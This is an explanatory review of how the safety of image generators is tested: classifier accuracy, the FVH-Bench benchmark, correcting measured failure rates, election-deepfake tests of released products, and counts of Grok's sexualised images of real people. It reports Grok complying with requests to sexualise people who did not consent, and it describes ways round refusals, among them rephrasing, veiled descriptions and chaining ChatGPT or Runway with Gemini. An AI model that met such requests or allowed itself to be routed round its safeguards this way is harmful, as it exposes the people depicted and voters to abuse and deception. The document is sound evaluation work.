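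Face verification can also mistake a lookalike for the celebrity. Tests of face verification often compare random strangers, which can understate this error. A prompt that describes a celebrity already fixes the sex, approximate age and perhaps the hair, so an invented person who fits the description will resemble the celebrity more than a random stranger would. A tester can estimate the error rate by requesting images of an anonymous person with the same general appearance and counting how many match the celebrity.

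Using several reference photographs makes a false match more likely if matching any one of them is enough. With five photographs and a 1% chance of a false match on each, the chance of at least one false match can reach 5%.

### Photographs and generated images

Many safety classifiers were trained on photographs, but testers use them on generated images. Qu and colleagues measured the difference with 10,146 images, about half from the web and half from Lexica. They tested five small classifiers and three vision-language models on 11 categories of unsafe content.

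Their measure was the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged images that really are unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the scores for sexual content. The last row shows what a program would score by flagging every image, calculated from the published image counts.

| Classifier | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
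| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Flagging everything | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The first three classifiers did worse on generated images. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet had no AI-generated pictures in their training data, whereas MultiHeaded, which was trained only on such pictures, did better on them. Qu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to training, but training can't explain all of it, because LLaVA, a general-purpose model, improved even more on generated images than MultiHeaded did.

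As the last row shows, an F1 score can mean little on its own. Flagging every generated image would have scored higher than the Stable Diffusion checker, NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, because 61% of those images were unsafe. Among the web images, 69% were unsafe. That difference could lower an F1 score by at most about 0.06, too little to explain the drops of more than 0.10 for the Stable Diffusion checker and NSFW_Detector.

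For hateful images, the mix of hateful and harmless images in the test set affects the score much more. Q16's score fell from 0.641 on web images to 0.336 on generated ones, but 22% of the web images were hateful, compared with 10% of the generated ones. Across both sets, Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of harmless ones. If those error rates stayed the same, the change in mix alone would lower its score from about 0.60 to 0.43. The mix, rather than how Q16 handles generated images, may therefore account for more than half of the drop.

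Qu and colleagues noticed two features in the misclassified pictures that are common in generated images, an artistic style and a grid of smaller pictures. They tested both by giving unsafe photographs that the classifiers had recognised an increasingly strong oil-painting style or turning them into grids. After they removed images whose scenes had been altered, 17 photographs and 153 variations remained. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger and the grids larger.

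Since the classifiers had been right about every original, any change could only lower the score. The steady decline with stronger changes is therefore better evidence than the drop itself. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a painted nude is unsafe. They counted it as unsafe, so a classifier with a more lenient rule for art would lose points.

The researchers then trained LLaVA on their own collection, including the generated images. On 800 generated images from another dataset, it scored 0.675 and GPT-4V scored 0.577. Its average lead across five outside datasets was much smaller (0.836 against 0.830).

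### Images that are harmful through their use

*FVH-Bench*, published by Zhu, Liu and colleagues in October 2026, tests images whose harm lies in what they help someone do, such as a forged bank record that contains no nudity, blood or hate symbol. The researchers call this "functional visual harm" and distinguish five functions: guiding a dangerous action, fabricating evidence, simulating an interface such as a chat, imitating an authority, and making a harmful message persuasive. The requests cover ten areas, including financial fraud, false medical advice, self-harm and extremism.

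A group of AI agents wrote and revised 750 candidate prompts. Five people reviewed each prompt that passed the automatic checks, and the 669 prompts that at least four of them approved were kept. The reviewers didn't consider whether any model could produce the image, so they didn't inflate the results by favoring prompts that were likely to succeed.

The 11 generators refused an average of 2.45% of requests, ranging from 0.45% for Wan 2.7 Image to 5.38% for GPT Image 2. Three language models graded each image from 1 to 5. The average grade was 4.46 for how fully the image contained the requested harm and about 3.9 for how well it would serve the harmful purpose. On the second measure, fabricated evidence scored lowest (3.57) and persuasive material scored highest (4.09).

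The share of results graded above 4 for containing the harm ranged from 16.62% for Wan 2.7 Image to 94.62% for GPT Image 2. The paper describes these figures as shares of assessed images, but GPT Image 2's figure and its refusal rate add up to exactly 100%. Several other figures also match a whole number of the 669 prompts but not a whole number of returned images. The figures are probably failure rates, calculated as shares of all prompts, in which case every image from GPT Image 2 scored above 4.

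Generators that followed their prompts more closely also produced more harmful images, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Zhu and colleagues associate this with greater capability. But the two measures overlap, because an image that closely follows a harmful request will nearly always be harmful.

In a separate comparison, five people rated 100 images and plain-text versions of the same requests. They judged the images more useful for all five harmful functions, especially for fabricated evidence and simulated interfaces.

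The researchers also tested detectors on 500 images that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images of similar types.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, image only | 14.6% | 0% |
| ImageGuard | 20.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4, image and prompt | 43.0% | 0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% | 0% |
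| Qwen3-VL, general policy | 49.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, general policy | 62.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL, separate questions | 80.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, separate questions | 90.8% | 0% |

The first six rows are dedicated safety detectors. They missed some images because their developers didn't build them to find that kind of content. LlavaGuard's default categories, for example, don't mention forged documents or false medical advice. This explains less of ShieldGemma 2's poor result, because the researchers gave it a policy that covered all ten areas. It still flagged harmful and harmless images about equally often, despite its recall of about 90% on Google's images.

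The last four rows show how much the instructions matter. Under the general policy, Qwen3-VL made one decision about the whole image. The other version had it answer separate questions about the image's content, the harm, and how the presentation supported it, which raised its recall by 30.6 points. The questions follow the same five functions as the benchmark, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. Because there were only 200 harmless images, a measured false positive rate of 0% could still mean a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

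### Correcting a measured rate

If a tester knows a classifier's recall and false positive rate, simple algebra can correct the measured rate. The classifier flags some unsafe images correctly and some harmless ones wrongly:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

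Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to AI judges.

Suppose a classifier flags 30% of a model's images, with a recall of 57% (Q16's recall on the AnimalFarm images) and a false positive rate of 5%. The corrected rate of unsafe images is (30 − 5) / (57 − 5), or about 48%. Of 1,000 images, about 481 would be unsafe. The classifier would flag 274 of those and 26 of the 519 harmless images, for a total of 300.

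The error rates have to come from images that people have labelled, and a small labelled set makes the result uncertain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this uncertainty. With 1,000 test images, 100 labelled unsafe images and 100 labelled harmless ones, the corrected 48% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The uncorrected 30% has a margin of only 3 points, so it looks more precise even though it is much less accurate.

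### When the correction fails

The correction becomes unreliable when recall is close to the false positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. With ShieldGemma 2's results on FVH-Bench, an observed rate of 5.5% would be corrected to 0%, and 5.6% to 100%.

If the observed rate is below the judge's false positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction in a study of scientific peer review, sets such results to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse case from tests of text-based agents, in which the judge flagged nothing in a whole batch. The formula then can't estimate how much the judge missed, and only human labels can show whether the true rate is zero.

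The classifier's recall can differ between image models, which is the most serious problem for comparisons. Suppose model A makes realistic pictures and model B makes painterly ones. The classifier recognises 80% of A's unsafe images and 50% of B's, with a false positive rate of 5% for both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe share | 40% | 55% |
| Observed | 35% | 30% |
| Corrected with a shared recall of 65% | 50% | 41% |

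Model B is worse but appears better, and the correction increases its apparent lead. Applying the same correction to both models cannot fix a wrong ranking, because it subtracts the same number from both rates and divides both by the same number.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows, with real data on text rather than images, that correcting an AI judge's scores with error rates shared across models can make a comparison less accurate. One language model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another on biology questions. The judge's raw verdicts placed the better model 12.7 points behind, and the correction placed it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the uncertainty range was −64 to +53 points. Separate rates need many more human labels to be useful.

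A moderation tool's overall recall may not apply to every image model. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study, OpenAI's moderation tool detected 30.4% of sexual images overall and flagged 45.8% of the images that AbsoluteReality made from sexual prompts. Dividing 45.8% by 30.4% to correct for missed images would put the true share of sexual images above 150%, which is impossible. The tool must have detected much more than 30.4% of this model's sexual images.

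A tester can avoid much of this problem by having people label a random sample of images from every model and content category. If recall is similar across models and categories, the tester can apply the same correction to all of them. If recall varies, an estimate based only on the labeled sample may be more reliable.

### Language models as judges

General-purpose models have clear advantages as judges because they can read text inside an image, apply a new policy without retraining, and cover many kinds of harm. GPT-4V had the best overall score in UnsafeBench, and the general-purpose models beat every dedicated detector on FVH-Bench.

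Zhu and colleagues also checked their three AI judges against people. Three raters independently scored each of 300 images without seeing the judges' scores or the generators' names. The rank correlation between the average human and AI scores was between 0.89 and 0.94 for each measure, and the average difference was 0.20 to 0.35 points on the five-point scale. This is good evidence that the judges can rank images roughly correctly.

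The correlation is weaker evidence for the percentages. The researchers chose images from across the range of scores, which makes a high correlation more likely than in a set where most images score between 4 and 5. A difference of 0.3 points can also move an image across the cut-off of 4. The 300 images came from 11 generators, and about 27 images per generator is too few to show reliably whether the judges scored some generators more harshly than others.

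The people and the AI judges received the same prompt, target harm and scoring rules, so their agreement shows that the AI judges applied the rules much as people did, but not that an ordinary viewer would interpret the images the same way. The three AI judges also agreed closely with each other, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93, but this does little to rule out mistakes they all make.

The wording of the instructions can also change the result. GPT-4V's overall score in UnsafeBench was 0.61 when Qu and colleagues asked only whether an image was safe, and 0.68 or 0.71 when they included definitions. They combined the answers to three versions of the question by majority vote, which made the method more reliable but more expensive. They also counted a refusal to answer as "unsafe", so a judge with strict safeguards could raise the tested model's measured failure rate by refusing to assess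 harmless images.

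## Tests of released products with requests for real people

Journalists and campaign groups have done much of the testing of how released products handle requests for images of real people. They write a list of requests, send it to each product through its public app or website, and record the responses. This tests the whole system, including its filters, and doesn't require direct access to the model.

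An outsider usually can't tell which safeguard stopped a request, but the form of the refusal can be a clue. For *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) sent 161 prompts on stigmatised topics to five image generators. When a generator blocked a request, it most often rejected the prompt itself. Less often, it made an image and withheld it, or showed a black screen. Midjourney blocked the least, and Microsoft's Image Creator, which ran DALL·E 3, blocked the most.

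Short lists of requests give imprecise rates. If a product fails on a share p of n requests, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a failure rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way with 40 requests, and 25 points with 15 requests. This calculation assumes a random sample, but testers pick their requests by hand. Companies also change their products without notice, so nobody can repeat a test on the old version.

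### Election pictures in 2024

*Fake Image Factories*, published in March 2024 by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a typical test of this kind. The group's researchers wrote 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election and tried each one on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Image Creator and DreamStudio, for a total of 160 runs.

The four tools produced election disinformation in 41% of 160 runs. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65% (26 of 40 prompts). The other three together produced it in about 40 of 120 runs, or 33%, and the difference is too large to be chance.

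An image counted only if at least two researchers agreed that it looked realistic and had no obvious errors, according to the television station WHDH. This is a sensible rule for measuring deception, but a tool could pass by drawing badly, because a clumsy picture of a candidate in handcuffs would have counted the same as a refusal to draw one.

The 41% also covers both requests for real people and requests that named no one, so it isn't a failure rate for requests for real people alone. Some prompts asked for a candidate in an invented situation, such as Joe Biden ill in hospital or Donald Trump in a jail cell. Others asked for scenes such as ballots in a dumpster.

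### The same prompts for eighteen weeks

A single test can't show whether a product's behavior changes over time. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) checked for changes by sending the same 400 prompts to three services every week from early August to the end of November 2024.

They also wanted requests that resembled real political news more closely than the centre's prompts did. They collected headlines from 31 news sites, some reliable and some not, and chose 25 for each of eight politicians. When a politician had too few headlines, they adapted ones about the party's presidential candidate. GPT-4o turned each headline into a request for a photograph and wrote a second version in different words. Many of the prompts were harmless, such as one for a governor looking thoughtful in an office.

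| Service | Model | Requests | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | DALL·E 3 | 7,200 | 1,227 | 17.0% |
| Stability AI | Stable Image Core | 7,200 | 1,063 | 14.8% |
| StarryAI | RealVisXL | 7,200 | 0 | 0% |

OpenAI and Stability AI have similar results in the table, but they handled requests for politicians very differently. OpenAI automatically rewrote the prompts it accepted before passing them to DALL·E 3. Every original prompt named a politician, but only 1% of the rewritten prompts contained a politician's name, and most of those kept "Vance" as someone's first name. For example, a request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a request for a Caucasian male politician on the campaign trail.

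So OpenAI's product let through 83% of the requests but probably drew few of the people named in them. Greene and colleagues measured how often it blocked or rewrote requests, but not whether the images looked like those people, so the actual failure rate is unknown. DALL·E 3 drew recognisable celebrities from 38% of ImplicitBench's descriptions on average, but those descriptions contained many more clues than "a Caucasian male politician".

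Stability AI blocked fewer than 1% of the prompts in a typical week until late October. The share then rose suddenly to about 64% and stayed high until two weeks after the election. Four weeks at 64% would account for about 1,020 of the service's 1,063 blocks, so its 14.8% average doesn't describe any actual week. The change mainly affected people on the two presidential tickets. Stability AI blocked 96% of the prompts about them and 31.5% of those about the other politicians.

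Testers would have been right to call Stability AI permissive in the middle of October and strict two weeks later. Greene and colleagues found no clear change in the company's policy that would explain the difference.

OpenAI's weekly rate was steadier, generally between 15% and 20%, but the prompts it blocked kept changing. Across all three services, only three prompts were blocked every week. Blocking also depended on wording. When OpenAI blocked at least one version of a prompt, it blocked both only about a quarter of the time. (The paper describes this figure as the chance that OpenAI blocked one version given that it had blocked the other, but the published totals imply that this chance was about 41%.) A user could therefore often get past a refusal by rephrasing, though the resulting picture would usually show someone other than the person requested.

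These results come from the companies' interfaces for software developers. Consumer apps can be stricter, as Cheng and colleagues found with DALL·E 3. OpenAI said that it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before the election. This shows that many people wanted such pictures, but the rejection rate can't be calculated without the total number of requests.

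### Fifteen people at a protest

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show each of fifteen well-known people, including politicians and technology executives, in the same scene, a protest. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes the test.

Grok accepted all fifteen names, and Meta AI accepted all but Taylor Swift. ChatGPT accepted about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. OpenAI's video app, Sora, showed a person only if the request tagged that person's "cameo", a likeness people create of themselves for others to use. Google's Gemini had been among the strictest products in the Tow Center's testing until Google released a new image model that October. Gemini then produced realistic pictures of Swift, Biden, Trump, Elon Musk and Andrew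 Cuomo.

The test used only fifteen names, so ChatGPT's true rate could easily be 30% or 70%. But chance can't explain the gap between Grok and Sora, or between Sora and ChatGPT, which are both OpenAI products. OpenAI told the magazine that hyperrealistic video and audio raise particular concerns about likeness and deception.

The Tow Center's test used plain requests, so its results are best read as what an ordinary user would get without much effort. People who try harder can get more. Reality Defender, a company that detects AI-generated media, used more sophisticated methods to make deepfakes (realistic fake footage of real people) on Sora within a day of its release.

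A model may also accept a request for a named person without producing a likeness. Grok and Meta AI both accepted requests for pictures of Zohran Mamdani, one of the mayoral candidates, but the pictures didn't look like him. Mamdani had become widely known only a few months before, so the models' training data may have included few pictures of him. A tester who counted only refusals would have recorded two safeguard failures, even though neither product made a recognisable picture of anyone.

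A person can check every face in a test of fifteen names, but larger studies need a program. They can use a celebrity classifier, which doesn't need a reference photograph from the tester. It compares a face with a set of celebrities and gives a confidence score for each match. *ReVision* (2026), which presents a method for replacing forbidden content in finished images, uses a classifier made by the image site Giphy. After *ReVision* had altered a celebrity's face, the classifier sometimes reported a different celebrity with a confidence of 0.11 to 0.26. The paper reasonably treats these as ambiguous matches, but a tester who set the cut-off at 0.1 would count them as likenesses. A celebrity classifier also can't identify anyone outside its set, so it is a poor choice for testing local politicians or people who became famous recently.

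### The Brennan Center's test and rerun

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six image generators in the spring of 2026 and again in October, shortly before the US midterm elections. Most of its requests were for ballots, polling places and official documents, but the generators sometimes added real people when no one had asked for them.

In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden describes the method he and his fellow researchers used. They started with false claims that come up at every election, such as stuffed ballot boxes and rigged machines, and asked several chatbots to write a hundred image prompts that would seem to support them. Most of the chatbots refused because the prompts would help spread disinformation. Grok wrote the prompts, and its first responses included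 an explanation that its rules did not list election disinformation as forbidden. In later runs, it wrote the prompts without this explanation.

The researchers then gave the prompts to the image generators, and every one produced deceptive pictures. The image generators may have complied more readily than the chatbots because the purpose is less obvious in a request for one picture of a person at a drop box than in a request for a hundred prompts to support a false claim.

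Norden was surprised by how much the tools added to the pictures, including government seals and real officials that nobody had requested. Preventing this requires a check on the finished picture, because a prompt filter that searches for names can't catch officials whose names never appear in the prompt.

The researchers also found ways around refusals by combining tools. The slower "thinking" version of ChatGPT refused to make a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security but offered one marked as fictional. The faster version then removed the mark on request. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes another case, in which the image generator Runway drew someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters, and Gemini put the ballots back. Runway would pass a test that scored each product separately,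 and Gemini might pass too if the test included only requests for new pictures, even though a user with access to both products could still make the fake.

EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the October rerun, one company had become much safer, two had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the others had changed little. The headline of the Brennan Center's article by Ahmed and Doyle (2026), *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, is too sweeping, since only two of the six companies got worse.

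OpenAI was evidently the company that improved. Ahmed writes that ChatGPT now answered the election-fraud prompts with cartoons, whereas in the spring it had occasionally made realistic fakes. For the Homeland Security memo, the faster version drew a cartoon and the slower one refused. This closed the gap the researchers had exploited between the two versions.

Meta AI got worse on at least one prompt. In April it refused to make a picture of a fake executive order on postal voting, but in October it made one, though some of the text was garbled. One changed answer is weak evidence that its policy changed. Throughout their study, Greene and colleagues saw OpenAI's service block a prompt one week and allow it another, without any sign of a policy change.

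Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark. That watermark had helped PolitiFact in June 2026, when it investigated a fake picture of a Californian voter stuffing ballots and found Gemini's logo in the bottom right corner. Gemini also detected the invisible watermark that Google still adds, which confirmed that the picture came from Google's tools. But most people who see a picture online won't upload it to the right company's detector. They may ask another chatbot, and the Brennan Center found that chatbots were bad at recognising AI-generated pictures, including ones they had made themselves.

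Another test from the same month casts doubt on OpenAI's improvement. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, requested images about candidates, while the Brennan Center mainly requested images about election fraud. OpenAI may have built a safeguard for ballots and official documents that doesn't cover embarrassing stories about politicians. The two groups may also have tested different versions of the generator.

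### Sexualised pictures made without consent

Sexualised pictures are harder to test because producing one may harm the person it shows. In early 2026, nine Reuters reporters avoided this problem by using photographs of themselves or colleagues. They wanted to know what Grok would still do after X had just announced new restrictions on what it could post publicly. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* reports that they asked Grok to sexualise the photographs and told it the people in them did not consent.

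Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, while rival products refused. These figures are more alarming than similar rates in the election tests because the requests are hard to interpret as innocent. The user had said outright that the person pictured objected, whereas a picture of a politician at a protest might be satire or an illustration for a news story.

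Requests that include a photograph can also target people too obscure for the model to depict from a name alone. The model can copy the face from the photograph, so anyone with a picture online is exposed. These tests are also easier to score, because the testers know whose face the model started from.

The share of requests that Grok met fell from 82% to 67% between the rounds, which might suggest that xAI had tightened its safeguards. A standard test compares the fall with the difference that chance would typically produce, using the combined rate of 74 out of 98, or 75.5%:

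z = (0.818 − 0.674) / √(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 1.6

By convention, a difference is statistically significant when z is at least 1.96. If nothing had changed, a gap this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3. The reporters would have needed about 140 requests in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

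Even that calculation is generous because it treats every request as independent, although the reporters reused a small group of people and some photographs may have been easier to get past the safeguards than others. Grok still met most of these requests in the second round, and its compliance rate was probably above 50% even allowing for sampling error.

In June 2026, reporters from the magazine WIRED searched for sexualised pictures that users had already made with Grok. They found dozens on Grok's website, showing celebrities and a member of Congress, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some of the pictures and videos were stylised and others looked like photographs, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked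 about it.

Dozens of pictures don't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many requests Grok refused. Some may date from before xAI announced its restrictions in January. But they had remained on the company's site, where anyone could find them, and that is a failure of moderation no matter when users made them.

InternetUA reports that users got around the restrictions with veiled descriptions instead of direct requests, and Clubic reports that guides to doing this were circulating openly. ImplicitBench was designed in 2024 to measure this weakness. Grok's rules may make it harder to fix. Musk had said that Grok could allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film. A product that allows some nudity can't simply block every nude image, so it must also work out whether the person shown is real.

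### What should count as a failure

Nearly everyone would call the pictures in the Reuters test failures. People disagree much more about the Tow Center's pictures of politicians at a protest, and a product's failure rate depends heavily on whether such pictures are counted as failures.

On the strictest view, a product shouldn't depict real people at all unless they have agreed. The instructions for human raters in *Ethical-Lens* (2024), a project on preventing misuse of open image models, describe any picture of a public figure made without consent as a serious privacy and ethical concern. By this standard, Grok failed the Tow Center's test for all fifteen people except Mamdani, whose picture didn't look like him. OpenAI had a similar policy in 2024, which prohibited pictures of public figures, including candidates and celebrities (Michigan Public, 2024). Sora's cameos apply the same principle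 but let people opt in.

A rule like this is simple to enforce, and the developer doesn't have to judge whether a picture is funny, fair or believable. But it also blocks a lot of ordinary political expression. Newspaper cartoonists have long drawn politicians without permission. In 2024, a commentator used Grok to make a picture of Trump emerging from a lion's den, then put it in his newsletter and sent it to campaign staff (Fortune, 2024). Few people would have mistaken it for a real photograph.

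When a product silently rewrites requests, the effect on users is easy to overlook. Greene and colleagues asked for a picture of Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, looking thoughtful in a professional setting, which is about as harmless as a request for a real person can be. OpenAI replaced him with an anonymous "male public figure". No refusal appeared in the data, but the user didn't get the picture they asked for.

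OpenAI later moved towards a more permissive view. When it introduced its new image model in 2025, Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, argued that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what people may create. Public figures could fill in a form to opt out of appearing in images. xAI has gone further in placing responsibility on users. Novak (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* that xAI sued a user over sexual images in July 2026 and described Grok in its complaint as a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

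xAI has some control over what Grok generates, which weakens the argument that Grok is a "neutral tool". The company announced restrictions in January, and rival products refused the requests that Grok accepted. Users are responsible for what they ask for, but that doesn't explain why one product should meet requests that its competitors decline.

A third standard is whether a picture could deceive people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate applied this standard by counting only realistic pictures, and ChatGPT's switch to cartoons follows the same logic. Most US state laws on political deepfakes are less strict and only require political actors to disclose that they used AI, according to The American Prospect (2026). Google's plans for the 2026 midterms rely on search and advertising policies against deception and manipulated media, according to Tech Policy Press. Such policies govern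 how a picture spreads more than whether anyone can make it.

Whether a picture is deceptive is difficult to judge from the picture alone, because it depends on the caption and the audience. Cuomo's campaign published an AI-generated advertisement showing him driving a subway train and washing the windows of a skyscraper. Nobody was likely to believe it, and he had obviously consented. Attack advertisements are less clear, because a campaign can call a scene satire while hoping that some viewers take it literally. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) lists defaced Bibles and upscale dinners among the scenes in advertisements for the 2026 midterms.

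Politicians don't apply the standards consistently either. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed a law against deceptive AI content in elections in 2024, and a year later he posted AI videos of a cartoonish JD Vance. The videos may have been legal, since they were not advertisements and hardly anyone could have mistaken them for real footage, but Columbia Journalism Review thought they contradicted the spirit of the law.

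The deception standard also misses part of the harm in sexual pictures. Viewers can tell from a label or a cartoon style that a picture is fake, but that doesn't mean the person shown agreed to it. Some of the pictures that WIRED found were stylised and still humiliating. Consent is therefore a better test than deception for sexual pictures. Deception is more workable for political pictures, because politicians could block caricatures of themselves if consent were generally required.

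An opt-out form lets a politician block satire as easily as deception, and it protects only public figures who know about it and fill it in. The Reuters reporters told Grok that the people in the photographs did not consent, and it still met most of their requests.

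## What a deployed system produced: Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

In the tests of election pictures and the Reuters test of Grok, the testers wrote the requests. Because Grok's account on X posts its pictures publicly, researchers could also study them without sending prompts, so their choice of requests couldn't skew the result. Around New Year 2026, they collected pictures the account had already posted, labelled a sample, and calculated what share was sexualised.

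The unsafe share this method measures depends on what users ask for, so it can rise when more people ask for sexualised pictures, even if the safeguards haven't changed. As with the Civitai pictures, outsiders don't know how many requests Grok received or refused, so they can't calculate a failure rate from the share.

### Editing other people's photographs

Much of the material came from editing photographs, not from text alone. An X user could tag Grok in a single public reply to somebody's post and ask it to alter the picture, and Grok would post the new version in the same thread. *An Empirical Analysis of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery on X* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) compares this with the older process, in which someone had to find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph, generate the picture in private and then publish it elsewhere.

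*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies were to somebody else's post. Users asked for a picture in at least a quarter of all the posts. The reply figures include people who only wanted Grok to answer a question, so they don't give the exact share of pictures that began as another person's photograph.

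### What AI Forensics found

Bouchaud also collected 20,000 pictures that Grok had posted in the same eight days, without filtering by content. About 8,500 users had requested them. A Google Gemini vision model labelled whether each picture showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini, and whether they were a recognisable public figure.

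People in minimal attire appeared in 53% of the pictures, and 81% of those pictures showed women. The sampling error on the 53% is about 0.7 percentage points, or about one point if each user's pictures were all alike. Bouchaud checked 100 pictures by hand and got matching fractions. A sample that small has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the check makes it unlikely that Gemini was badly wrong but could easily have missed an error of five points.

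About 6% of the pictures showed public figures, more than 350 people in all. Roughly a third of these people were political figures, and Donald Trump, Elon Musk and several footballers appeared most often. Bouchaud infers that most of the people in the other pictures were ordinary users or minor influencers. The 6% figure is probably too low, because Gemini can't identify everyone who is well known somewhere. The report doesn't give the number of these pictures that were sexualised or deceptive, so the figure isn't a rate of harmful depictions.

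The sample also contained restricted symbols, including Nazi flags, SS insignia and ISIS propaganda flags. Bouchaud gives no count, so we can't estimate how often Grok produced them. But the safeguards did fail on some plain requests, in which users named the symbols they wanted.

### From 20,000 pictures to three million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose 2024 election test used prompts of its own, took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from 29 December to 8 January. It counted 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The centre then scaled this up to all the pictures Grok had posted in those eleven days:

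estimated total = (sexualised pictures in sample / pictures in sample) × all pictures

Applying the sample's 65% share to the total of about 4.62 million pictures gives about 3.0 million. With a sample of 20,000, the margin of sampling error is only 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or 0.66 percentage points, which is about 30,000 pictures either way.

The classifier adds much more uncertainty. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that the centre used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to label the pictures, with an F1 score of 95%. That score alone doesn't show whether the model flagged too many pictures or too few. Suppose it applies to the sexualised label and to this sample. If every flag was correct, recall was about 90% and the true share is 72%. If the model flagged every sexualised picture, about 10% of its flags were wrong and the true share is 59%. The total could therefore be from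 about 2.7 million to 3.3 million, a range roughly ten times as wide as the one from sampling error.

Estimates for rare categories are less precise. The centre estimated that Grok had posted about 23,000 sexualised pictures of children by scaling up from 101 pictures in its sample. The 95% margin of error for a count this small is about 1.96 times its square root, which is 20 pictures, or roughly 20%. Sampling error alone therefore gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

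The centre's researchers checked all of these pictures by hand, which should have removed most of the false positives. The check couldn't recover pictures that GPT-4.1-mini had missed, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Cartoon images of children were a separate category, estimated at about 9,900. That estimate corresponds to only about 43 sampled pictures and has a margin of error of around 30%.

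Bouchaud found fewer such cases. Gemini classified 2% of the AI Forensics sample, or about 400 pictures, as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but most of those people were not in minimal attire. A manual review found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with 0.5% of the centre's. The gap is too large to be due to chance. The centre's definition was broader, and more of its sample came from the busiest days.

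Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in the centre's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after a post was removed, the picture could still be opened through its direct URL.

### Different definitions, different shares

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a separate count made for the New York Times. Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, according to data from an analytics company. The journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 pictures from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

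| Count | Dates | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised photorealistic pictures of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |

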